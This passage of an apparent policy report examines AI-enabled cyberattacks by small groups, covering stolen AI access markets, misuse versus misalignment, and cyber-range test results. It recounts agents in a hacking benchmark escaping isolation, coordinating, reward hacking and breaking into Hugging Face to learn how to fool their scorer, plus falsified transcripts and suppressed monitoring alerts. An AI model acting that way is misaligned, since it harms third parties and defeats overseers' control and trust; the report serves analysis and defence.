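Even a high benchmark score would not show that an agent could support itself. According to Qu and colleagues, no comprehensive benchmark measures both revenue and operating cost. Some agent systems use so much computing that they could finish a job and still lose money on it. Mistakes also build up over long projects, because an agent tends to treat its own earlier output as correct.

The best-known case of an agent with money is Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Someone gave it some of a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, which it promoted to its followers, and its holding rose to more than $1 million. The investor Marc Andreessen had also given it $50,000. Truth Terminal was closer to performance art than to a business, and much of its appeal was its novelty. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on issuing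 joke coins, which makes them vulnerable to any change in a platform's rules.

Financial software is a more worrying source of income. A smart contract can hold large sums, and a flaw in its code may let a thief take them without deceiving anyone or breaking in anywhere. Researchers have begun to use benchmarks to test how well agents can exploit such flaws, and Marino and Juels call these benchmarks promising but incomplete. A score on one of them would also overstate what a thief could expect to earn, because many people, including the contracts' owners, may be searching the same contracts, and only the first thief to find a flaw gets the money.

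### Can an agent get its own computers?

An agent with money still has to find someone who will rent it a machine. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, measured the skills an agent would need to copy itself. The agents tested could use cloud companies' systems to start machines, but they could not pass identity checks and struggled against even moderately realistic security measures. Their underlying models are now well over a year old, so the results may understate what current models can do.

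When an AI agent faces an identity check, a person in the small group using it can show a passport, but this gives the police a name. Larger purchases bring closer scrutiny. A long-term contract for many chips usually requires an established business, a credit check and proof that the sale complies with export rules.

Some computing providers already accept cryptocurrency, and companies including Google and Coinbase have published standards that let software pay other software directly. These standards are meant for ordinary commerce, and they remove much of the difficulty of payment. Little computing is available on such terms so far. One provider that sells to agents advertises hundreds of high-end chips, far fewer than the largest cloud companies have.

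### The trade in stolen AI access

Criminals can skip the purchase by using someone else's account. In what security firms call LLMjacking, an attacker obtains a company's login details for a cloud or AI service and runs models at the company's expense. This removes the attacker's inference cost, usually a large term in the break-even formula, and the account is in the victim's name.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims of this crime at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) summarises Google's November threat report, which also draws on the work of its incident-response firm Mandiant. According to that summary, some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million before anyone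 stopped the abuse.

That is as much as the whole budget of an OC3 operation. The comparison overstates the thief's resources, because the $1 million is what the victim was billed, and an OC3 operation also has to pay ten professionals. But at $32 a week, it would take about 600 years to reach $1 million.

Many thieves sell the access instead of using it. Underground shops called "LLM mixers" pass their customers' requests through a pool of stolen accounts, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that Google found prices between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces. Companies charge for language models by the token, which is often a little shorter than an English word. An amateur at OC1, with $1,000 to spend, could buy 40 million tokens at the highest price and 10 billion at the lowest.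 Some sellers also offer models with their safeguards disabled.

The trade in stolen access to AI services was organised by the start of 2026. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that researchers at Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Three connected parties split the work of finding exposed AI services, checking that they worked and selling access to them. A group that buys from such sellers doesn't need the skill to steal an account, but the sellers could expose the group.

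Thieves steal computing power as well as access to AI models. In April 2026, an attacker used a leaked access token to start machines with powerful graphics processors on a victim's account, according to SiliconANGLE. Google also suspects a China-linked espionage group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. Running models this way avoids sending requests to a commercial AI company, which might notice what they were for. A state probably backs that group, but any group that could break into a suitable system could do the same.

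Stolen access rarely lasts. In one case in Google's report, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the victim's credentials were revoked. A group that depends on stolen accounts has to replace them as fast as it loses them, and a self-copying agent faces the same problem. Stolen access therefore suits a burst of activity, such as scanning thousands of websites for a known flaw, better than an operation that has to run quietly for a year.

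### The objection that no agent funds itself

Nobody has yet found an agent that pays all its own costs over a long period without human help. Critics conclude that running costs may exceed what agents can earn. Qu and colleagues accept this for the near term and say it helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists. But they argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything, or all the time. It could keep running on income from one narrow kind of work or from occasional good periods, and they expect the range of profitable work to widen as models improve and computing gets cheaper.

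The reply shows that self-funding agents are possible, but gives little indication of how much they would earn. Cheaper computing is available to everyone, so if an agent that costs a dollar an hour to run can write profitable blog posts, thousands of people will run one, and competition will push the income down towards a dollar an hour. Legal work that any agent can do may therefore cover an agent's running costs without producing much surplus. Competition affects theft less, although thieves also compete for victims.

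A related objection is that cloud companies and governments will keep such agents under control. Qu and colleagues reply that control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is a reasonable answer to whether a self-sovereign agent will ever appear. It is a weaker answer to the danger from small groups, which depends a good deal on how many groups can get money and computing and how long they can keep them.

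The absence of self-funding agents also does not rule out misuse, because a small group can supply what its agents lack. It can provide the first few thousand dollars, show a passport or buy a stolen account, and step in when an agent gets stuck. With that help, agents that lose money on all legitimate work could still be useful to a gang that makes its money from extortion.

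## How does this threat differ from an agent that misbehaves on its own?

An extortion gang needs agents that follow its instructions, but in a notorious 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without being asked to. When California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, the state warned of cyberattacks "on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). People fear that small groups will attack much the same targets. The damage could be similar, but it has different causes and calls for different remedies.

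### Four ways an AI system can cause harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, sorts the risks of advanced AI into four kinds. In misuse, a user tells the system to do something harmful that its developer does not want. In misalignment, the system does something harmful that it knows its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural harm comes from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

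The birdwatching club's agent could do harm in all four ways. If the secretary tells it to break into a rival club's website, that is misuse. If she asks only for more members, and it raids the rival's membership list despite instructions to stay out of other people's systems, that is misalignment. If it deletes a year of photographs because it mistakes them for duplicates, that is an accident. If thousands of clubs' agents all rent machines from one provider on the first warm weekend of spring and its service collapses, the harm is structural, because each agent acted reasonably.

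The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, so accidents and misalignment fall under one heading. DeepMind's classification separates accidents from misalignment by what the system knew, which is hard to establish for a program. Researchers mostly infer it from the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. When people say an agent "knew" or "believed" something, they usually mean that it wrote as much there and acted accordingly.

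### Why obedience helps in one case and hurts in the other

Misalignment occurs when an agent departs from the wishes of a user who wants nothing harmful, so making the agent follow instructions better solves the problem. In misuse, the user intends harm, and the same improvement makes the agent more dangerous.

A short formula shows how the two pull against each other. Let *p* be the share of users who are malicious and *o* the chance that an agent does what its user asks. Let *H*_u be the harm when it obeys a malicious user and *H*_m the harm when it disobeys an honest one. If refusing a malicious user does no harm, the average harm per task is

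*p* × *o* × *H*_u + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o*) × *H*_m.

More obedience lowers this total as long as *H*_u/*H*_m is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If one user in a thousand is malicious, this holds as long as a malicious user can do less than 999 times as much harm as a disobedient agent. Inside a malicious group, *p* is 1, so more obedience always raises the total.

Developers try to avoid this trade-off by training agents to put the developer's rules ahead of the user's requests, such as by refusing to write ransomware when a user asks for it. This protects the public only while the developer controls the model, and the developer loses that control once a group runs an open-weight copy on its own machines.

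The two threats differ in other ways too.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the intent | A person who wants the harm | No person; the agent pursues something that neither its developer nor its user wanted |
| Warning signs | Threats, grudges, suspicious purchases and requests | Cheating in tests, ignoring limits, hiding actions |
| What deters | Fear of arrest, or a poor chance of success | Nothing that frightens a person deters the agent, but lawsuits and fines can deter its developer |
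| Which safeguard works | Refusals, identity checks, closing accounts | Better training, isolation, monitoring, a way to stop the agent |
| Who is liable | The user first, and perhaps a careless developer | The developer, or whoever was running the agent |
| How the risk grows with the number of users | With the number of people who have access and the share of them who are malicious | With the number and length of tasks, even if every user is honest |

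The last row uses the same arithmetic as the earlier estimate of how many people might attack. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious incident, an honest company that sets its agents a million tasks has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Better training can lower the rate of incidents per task, but it can't change how many users want to attack. If training cuts the rate a hundredfold, the company's probability of an incident falls to about 1 per cent, though it returns to 63 per cent once the company sets a hundred million tasks.

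The calculation treats each task as independent, which is doubtful when every agent is a copy of the same model. The copies share any flaw in the model, and copies that can communicate may make one another worse. Both problems seem to have occurred at OpenAI in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had no reason to attack it. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its own models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had also left off some of the safeguards it applies to public products, to see what the models could do.

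Many of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the assigned flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

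The agents bypassed the controls that separated them from each other and from the internet, and began to share a message board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and some login details. The attack ended on July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

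Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. They concluded that the agents were mainly after information about the scorer, the program that marks the test. The agents had found a way to work out their flags within hours. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they wrote that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They were looking for records of other test runs at Hugging Face that might show how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

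OpenAI puts more weight than METR on plain cheating, calling the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes how much the agents wrote about the scorer. METR's explanation better fits the fact that most of the agents already had the right flag and kept going for days.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to four patterns. The models had learned to collect rewards by unintended means (reward hacking), and training had reinforced some of this. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. They had also learned to work in teams on some tasks, and OpenAI thinks this spread to tasks where they were supposed to work alone. Finally, they adopted goals from one another. For example, one agent paused after writing that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline,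 and the first treated the message as permission.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. Some agents had already risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the rest. Others declined to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical".

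This affects how the incident should be classified in DeepMind's scheme. The transcripts that METR read point to misalignment, because agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task and then joined it. A few weeks earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was simply completing a task, which would make the break-in an accident. Fortune's claim that the agents meant no damage is better supported. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn’t trying to break things".

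METR's explanation of the motives is less certain than its counts. The transcripts were so long that its investigators had to have other AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught them making errors and could not rule out that some had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had falsified, although all the falsifications METR found were small tests. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the main evidence on that is OpenAI's own account.

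### Warnings that a developer could have acted on

The behaviour started more than two months before the attack. OpenAI's timeline begins on May 12, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage, and a security team repaired the damage. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, so OpenAI restarted its tests, and agents built a new board within days. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

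A developer that wants to prevent its agents from misbehaving has tools that work. When OpenAI repeated the test, it found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure if they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with the benefit of hindsight. It also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

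Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have been, according to NPR. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies before the Hugging Face investigation. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its hacking tests. METR cites the report as a sign that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

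This gives little reason to expect warnings of misuse. OpenAI had the records of every agent and an interest in reading them. A gang's agents may show no sign of misalignment because they are doing what the gang wants, and the gang will not publicly report what they do.

### Four cases on the boundary

The researchers who described highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) treat a HACCA as a tool while somebody directs it, and as an actor in its own right if its operators can no longer direct, change or stop it. They consider the second possibility more speculative but potentially more serious. The distinction helps with cases that involve both a person's bad intentions and an agent's bad behaviour.

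Suppose a gang sends an agent to attack one company and loses control of it. The attack began as misuse but has become a loss of control, and arresting the gang no longer stops the attack. Ordinary malicious software has also spread further than its makers intended. Stuxnet, a program aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, infected computers in several other countries. The Morris worm of 1988 infected thousands of machines within a day, about a tenth of those then on the internet. An agent that could change its methods would be harder to remove than either.

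Malicious owners also have a reason to supervise their agents less, because each time a person steps in to restart an agent or rent it a server, investigators get another chance to identify that person. The HACCA researchers expect this to push operators towards giving agents more autonomy. They still think operators are unlikely to lose control of early HACCAs, since an agent would have to fund itself and keep to its own aims while several parties tried to shut it down. A gang that wants its ransom also needs an agent it can call off, so criminals might build in this safeguard themselves.

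An outsider can also misuse an honest owner's agent by hijacking it. The owner intends no harm and the agent may have no goal of its own, but it takes instructions from the wrong person. Telling the agent to be more obedient doesn't help unless it can also recognise whose instructions to follow. The agent at OpenAI that accepted a stranger's "GO" had this weakness, although the stranger was another agent. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

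The hardest case to classify is an agent whose owner tells it only to make money. Qu and colleagues point out that such an agent may discover that spam or fraud pays better than lawful work, and gradually move into crime without anyone planning it. A person has to consider prison, but an agent that counts only revenue has no such reason to stop and treats the risk of losing an account as a business expense. Qu and colleagues think that training agents to respect the law would make this drift much less likely, but they don't expect it to prevent every case.

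Whether this counts as misuse depends mostly on what the owner knew and wanted. An agent that commits fraud without its owner knowing or wanting it is misaligned, but if the owner suspected fraud and chose not to look, the case is closer to misuse, even if the agent and its instructions are the same. The agent might also involve other people without their knowing its purpose. Services such as RentaHuman already let agents hire humans for physical tasks, and a person who delivers a parcel for an agent may have no idea what it is for.

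Somebody could also release an agent to run without an owner, though it would have to fund itself to keep running. Qu and colleagues think some developers might do this as an experiment, much as Bitcoin's inventor released a system that no longer needed its creator. If the developer gave the agent a criminal goal, the release is misuse, even if the crime happens years later. An agent that turns to crime after being given a harmless goal is misaligned, and nobody is there to correct it.

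### Is the distinction too neat?

One objection is that the distinction matters to philosophers and lawyers but not to anyone under attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents with it until July 20. In the meantime, Hugging Face had to cut off the intruders and find out what they had taken, just as it would have with a criminal gang. A hospital whose records disappear would be in the same position.

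Both threats also depend on the same abilities. An agent that can break into a company to learn about a test can also break into one to steal money. OpenAI itself warns that as such capabilities spread, "others may also use them deliberately to carry out attacks". A misalignment incident is therefore evidence about misuse, because it shows what the models can do when nothing restrains them.

How much evidence this attack provides about small groups depends on what it would cost them. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each of the 700 attacking agents used ten million tokens, the total would be seven billion. At the prices Google found in underground markets for stolen AI access, that would cost between $700 and $175,000, well within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. The ten million figure is a guess, and the research model behind most of the attack was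 never for sale. The estimate also counts only the 700 attacking agents, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands, most of which contributed nothing. Still, money alone would probably not have stopped a well-funded gang from attempting something on this scale.

A gang might have found it harder to get the same result on purpose. OpenAI's agents explored many routes and settled on one that worked, without anyone having chosen Hugging Face in advance, whereas a gang that wants to attack a particular hospital can't switch to an easier target. The agents also failed in their actual aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer. But a gang could direct its agents towards one aim, while OpenAI's agents often got in one another's way.

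The best reply to the objection is that threats with the same causes can still need different defences. Some defences work against both. Patching a server protects it from intruders whatever their motive, and a developer that guards its models well makes it harder for criminals to steal them and for the models to copy themselves. But the measures that cut OpenAI's problem a hundredfold work only if whoever runs the agents wants them to work, and a malicious user would leave them out. Conversely, checking every customer's identity would not have helped in July, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers.

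A government that treats deliberate misuse and agents' own misbehavior as one problem could therefore spend money in the wrong place. If it responded to the Hugging Face incident only with checks on customers, laboratories could still test dangerous models carelessly. Requiring only that agents behave better would give small groups more reliable agents to misuse.

### Who answers for the harm?

The law does not recognise software as a legal person, so an AI system can't be a defendant, and courts look for a developer, operator or user to hold responsible. When someone misuses an agent, that user is the obvious person to prosecute, though it is unsettled whether the developer should also be liable. If a misaligned agent causes harm that no user wanted, courts look to whoever built it or set it running.

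Two American lawsuits against OpenAI show the difference. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General accused the company of aiding mass shooters through ChatGPT, among other things. People chose to commit those crimes, and Florida argues that a carelessly made product helped them. Its claims include negligence, strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault) and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

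California's case, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, concerns what OpenAI's agents did without any such user. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out protections while testing them, and assured the public that it was supervising the tests closely. The two claims are unfair and deceptive business practices and public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community.

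*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. This argument is shrewd because it lets the state concentrate on what people at OpenAI knew and decided, without having to prove why the agents acted as they did, which even METR could establish only tentatively. The company's timeline, which includes warnings in May, is likely to help the state.

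California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, though a court might count violations quite differently. The state also wants a court order changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more to the company.

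OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to its published technical reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But if every laboratory has seen such behaviour, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. California says in its complaint that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI says in its published account that it learned from an internal alert on July 19 and then notified Hugging Face. No court has ruled on any of this.

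Attribution was fairly easy in the end because OpenAI had the records and came forward. A criminal would not volunteer records, and might even blame misalignment, claiming that the agent had acted on its own. The best evidence against such a claim would be the instructions the agent received. The developer of a closed model may have a copy of them, but if the agent runs on an open-weight model, the only copy may be on the suspect's computer.

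An ownerless agent is the hardest case for the law because it may keep changing long after its developer has lost interest or disappeared. Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, similar to a company's, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They warn that malicious developers could use this status to avoid liability, and prefer to let courts seize an agent's funds while keeping people liable if they helped deploy it or profited from it. But if the agent keeps its funds in a cryptocurrency that nobody can freeze, a court could have no way to collect.

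## What have AI agents done in controlled tests of attack?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to be taking a hacking test. Governments and security companies run many such tests, and the results are the main laboratory evidence for the argument's second premise, that agents supply skilled labour cheaply. By December 2026 the best models were taking over a simulated company network in every run they finished. But nobody was defending that network, and a model's score does not measure how much it would help someone attack a real one.

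### How a cyber range works

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, like those OpenAI set its agents, and they mostly test one skill at a time. AISI describes a cyber range as a controlled network that simulates real systems. In a range, the agent has to combine many skills over many steps to reach a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. An agent may use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt.

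Testers can count full completions or average the number of steps an agent completes. The 2026 paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* instead groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one. Partial scores show progress sooner, but a thief who wants the data at the end may get little from the first 22 steps.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failures averaged about 18. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished 6 times out of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 times. AISI has since built harder ranges.

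| Range | What it simulates | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 steps on average) |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
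| | | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security controls | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes 3 times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so luck alone could explain the rise from 3 to 6. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the results on Zero Energy, where one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded.

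Jumps like that happen partly because the attacks require many steps in a row. If an agent has the same chance *p* of getting through each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt, it finishes with probability *p*^32. That is 3 per cent at *p* = 0.9 and 72 per cent at *p* = 0.99. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry many of them, but the formula shows how a modest gain in reliability in each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does.

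### The hardened network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and published the results on December 1, 2026. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers, so an agent has to find a way in that they did not know about. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

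GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure used in headlines, and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An amateur at OC1, with $1,000 to spend, could pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. This fits OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", a level that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines partly by novel attacks on hardened targets.

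Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was there to respond to it. One of Windows's standard protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. Mathur quotes AISI's conclusion that the agents began from "a position of assumed compromise" in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore better evidence about what an agent can do inside a network than about whether it could get in.

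In other ways a real company might be an easier target. The simulated network was small and new, without the forgotten machines and careless users that most organisations have. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

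The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could all raise the score. But the score does not establish a minimum level of success against a real company, because the agents faced no defenders who could remove them.

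A test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, supports this distinction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. Its evasion score was 52 per cent, up from 51. Irregular also found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", though evaluators evidently use "hardened" for different degrees of protection. The nearly flat evasion score is some evidence that agents are improving faster at breaking in than at going unnoticed.

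### How quickly the scores are rising

Because each range is different, AISI cannot use the ranges to measure a steady rate of progress. It instead uses time horizons, which it measures on a separate set of shorter hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and relied on expert judgement of how long the others would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent success, which means it was estimated to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

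When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, the implied yearly growth rose from almost threefold to almost sixfold. AISI reports that the newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out of the data, so the trend does not depend on one unusual model. The institute also calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks.

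The method has nearly reached its limit. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep scores comparable over time, while it allows 100 million on its ranges. Without the lower cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

Results on the ranges suggest that progress has not slowed since. No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April, and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, finished the much harder Zero Energy in every uninterrupted run. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare, reports that progress in 2026 outpaced the institute's forecasts, even though the institute kept raising them during the year.

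### Tests on industrial systems

AISI's Cooling Tower range is built around operational technology (OT). The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the result showed little about how well it could handle industrial controls. In May, the newer version finished the range in 3 out of 10 attempts. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no active defenders.

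Two companies published OT tests in October 2026. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American government contractor, published the first on October 6. It ran the test in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, which stood in for a manufacturing plant and contained hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that frontier models met all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer edge of the network. In another test, the agents found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes.

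The Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that Booz Allen used two models and withheld their names. Its staff gave the models the networks' boundaries and general directions, but no source code, technical documents or detailed guidance on industrial systems. The models needed a person's approval before exploiting any vulnerability or taking any action with a physical effect. The tests therefore show that agents can work out what to do next in an unfamiliar plant, but not what would happen if nobody checked each dangerous step.

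For a time, firewalls, separation between parts of the network and security software slowed the models or flagged their activity, and a setting on one machine stopped them from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another way. In one test, an agent detected that its change to an operator's display had had no effect, worked out why and corrected it. A skilled engineer could have done most of what the agents did, but a single run combined work that used to take several specialists and days of effort. For a small group that can't recruit those specialists, this matters more than a new kind of attack would.

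Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings. In August it had published *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a separate test of 18 American and Chinese models. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the company concluded from this test that abilities once confined to states were coming within reach of criminals, which is close to the strong version of the claim. At the same time, it launched a product that misleads attacking agents with false signals, and reported that such counter-measures cut the agents' success by more than 95 per cent. If that figure holds up, tests without such defences considerably overstate the danger to anyone who has them. However, both the warning about criminals and the 95 per cent figure come from the company selling the product. As Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out, Booz Allen also chose the objectives and setting of its industrial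 tests, and only independent replication would show how widely the results apply.

The second study, from the cybersecurity company Frenos, tested planning. Researchers gave ten models a description of an industrial target, the access they already had, the actions open to them and the goal. The models had to arrange the actions into a working sequence, and the researchers checked whether each plan would have reached the goal in a simulation. The 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The models had no real equipment to control, so there was no physical action for a person to approve.

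Three commercial models produced workable plans in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of attempts. *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, from the Italian outlet Key4biz, reports that three other frontier models succeeded in 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. Frenos did not name any of these models. Some of the gap could come from models refusing the task rather than being unable to do it, and a success rate alone does not separate the two.

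The open-weight results matter most for a small group, because no developer can cut off its access to such a model. At a success rate of 36.2 per cent, five attempts would produce at least one workable plan 89 per cent of the time if each attempt were independent, about the same as one attempt at a 90 per cent success rate. The group would still have to recognise the workable plan, and repetition would not help if the model failed on the same targets every time. Frenos measured this by separating coverage, the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded.

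The weaker open-weight scores may not last either. The NCSC's Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

Frenos found that even the good plans had faults, as models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. It also said its study did not show that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. However, Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the researchers guided the models with fairly simple software, and that better tools might have raised the scores.

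### What the tests leave out

The most important omission is an alert defender. None of AISI's three ranges had people responding to intrusions, and on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower an agent lost nothing by setting off alarms. In a real network, a failed attempt may warn the defenders. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failure leads the defenders to shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

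*s*/(*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)).

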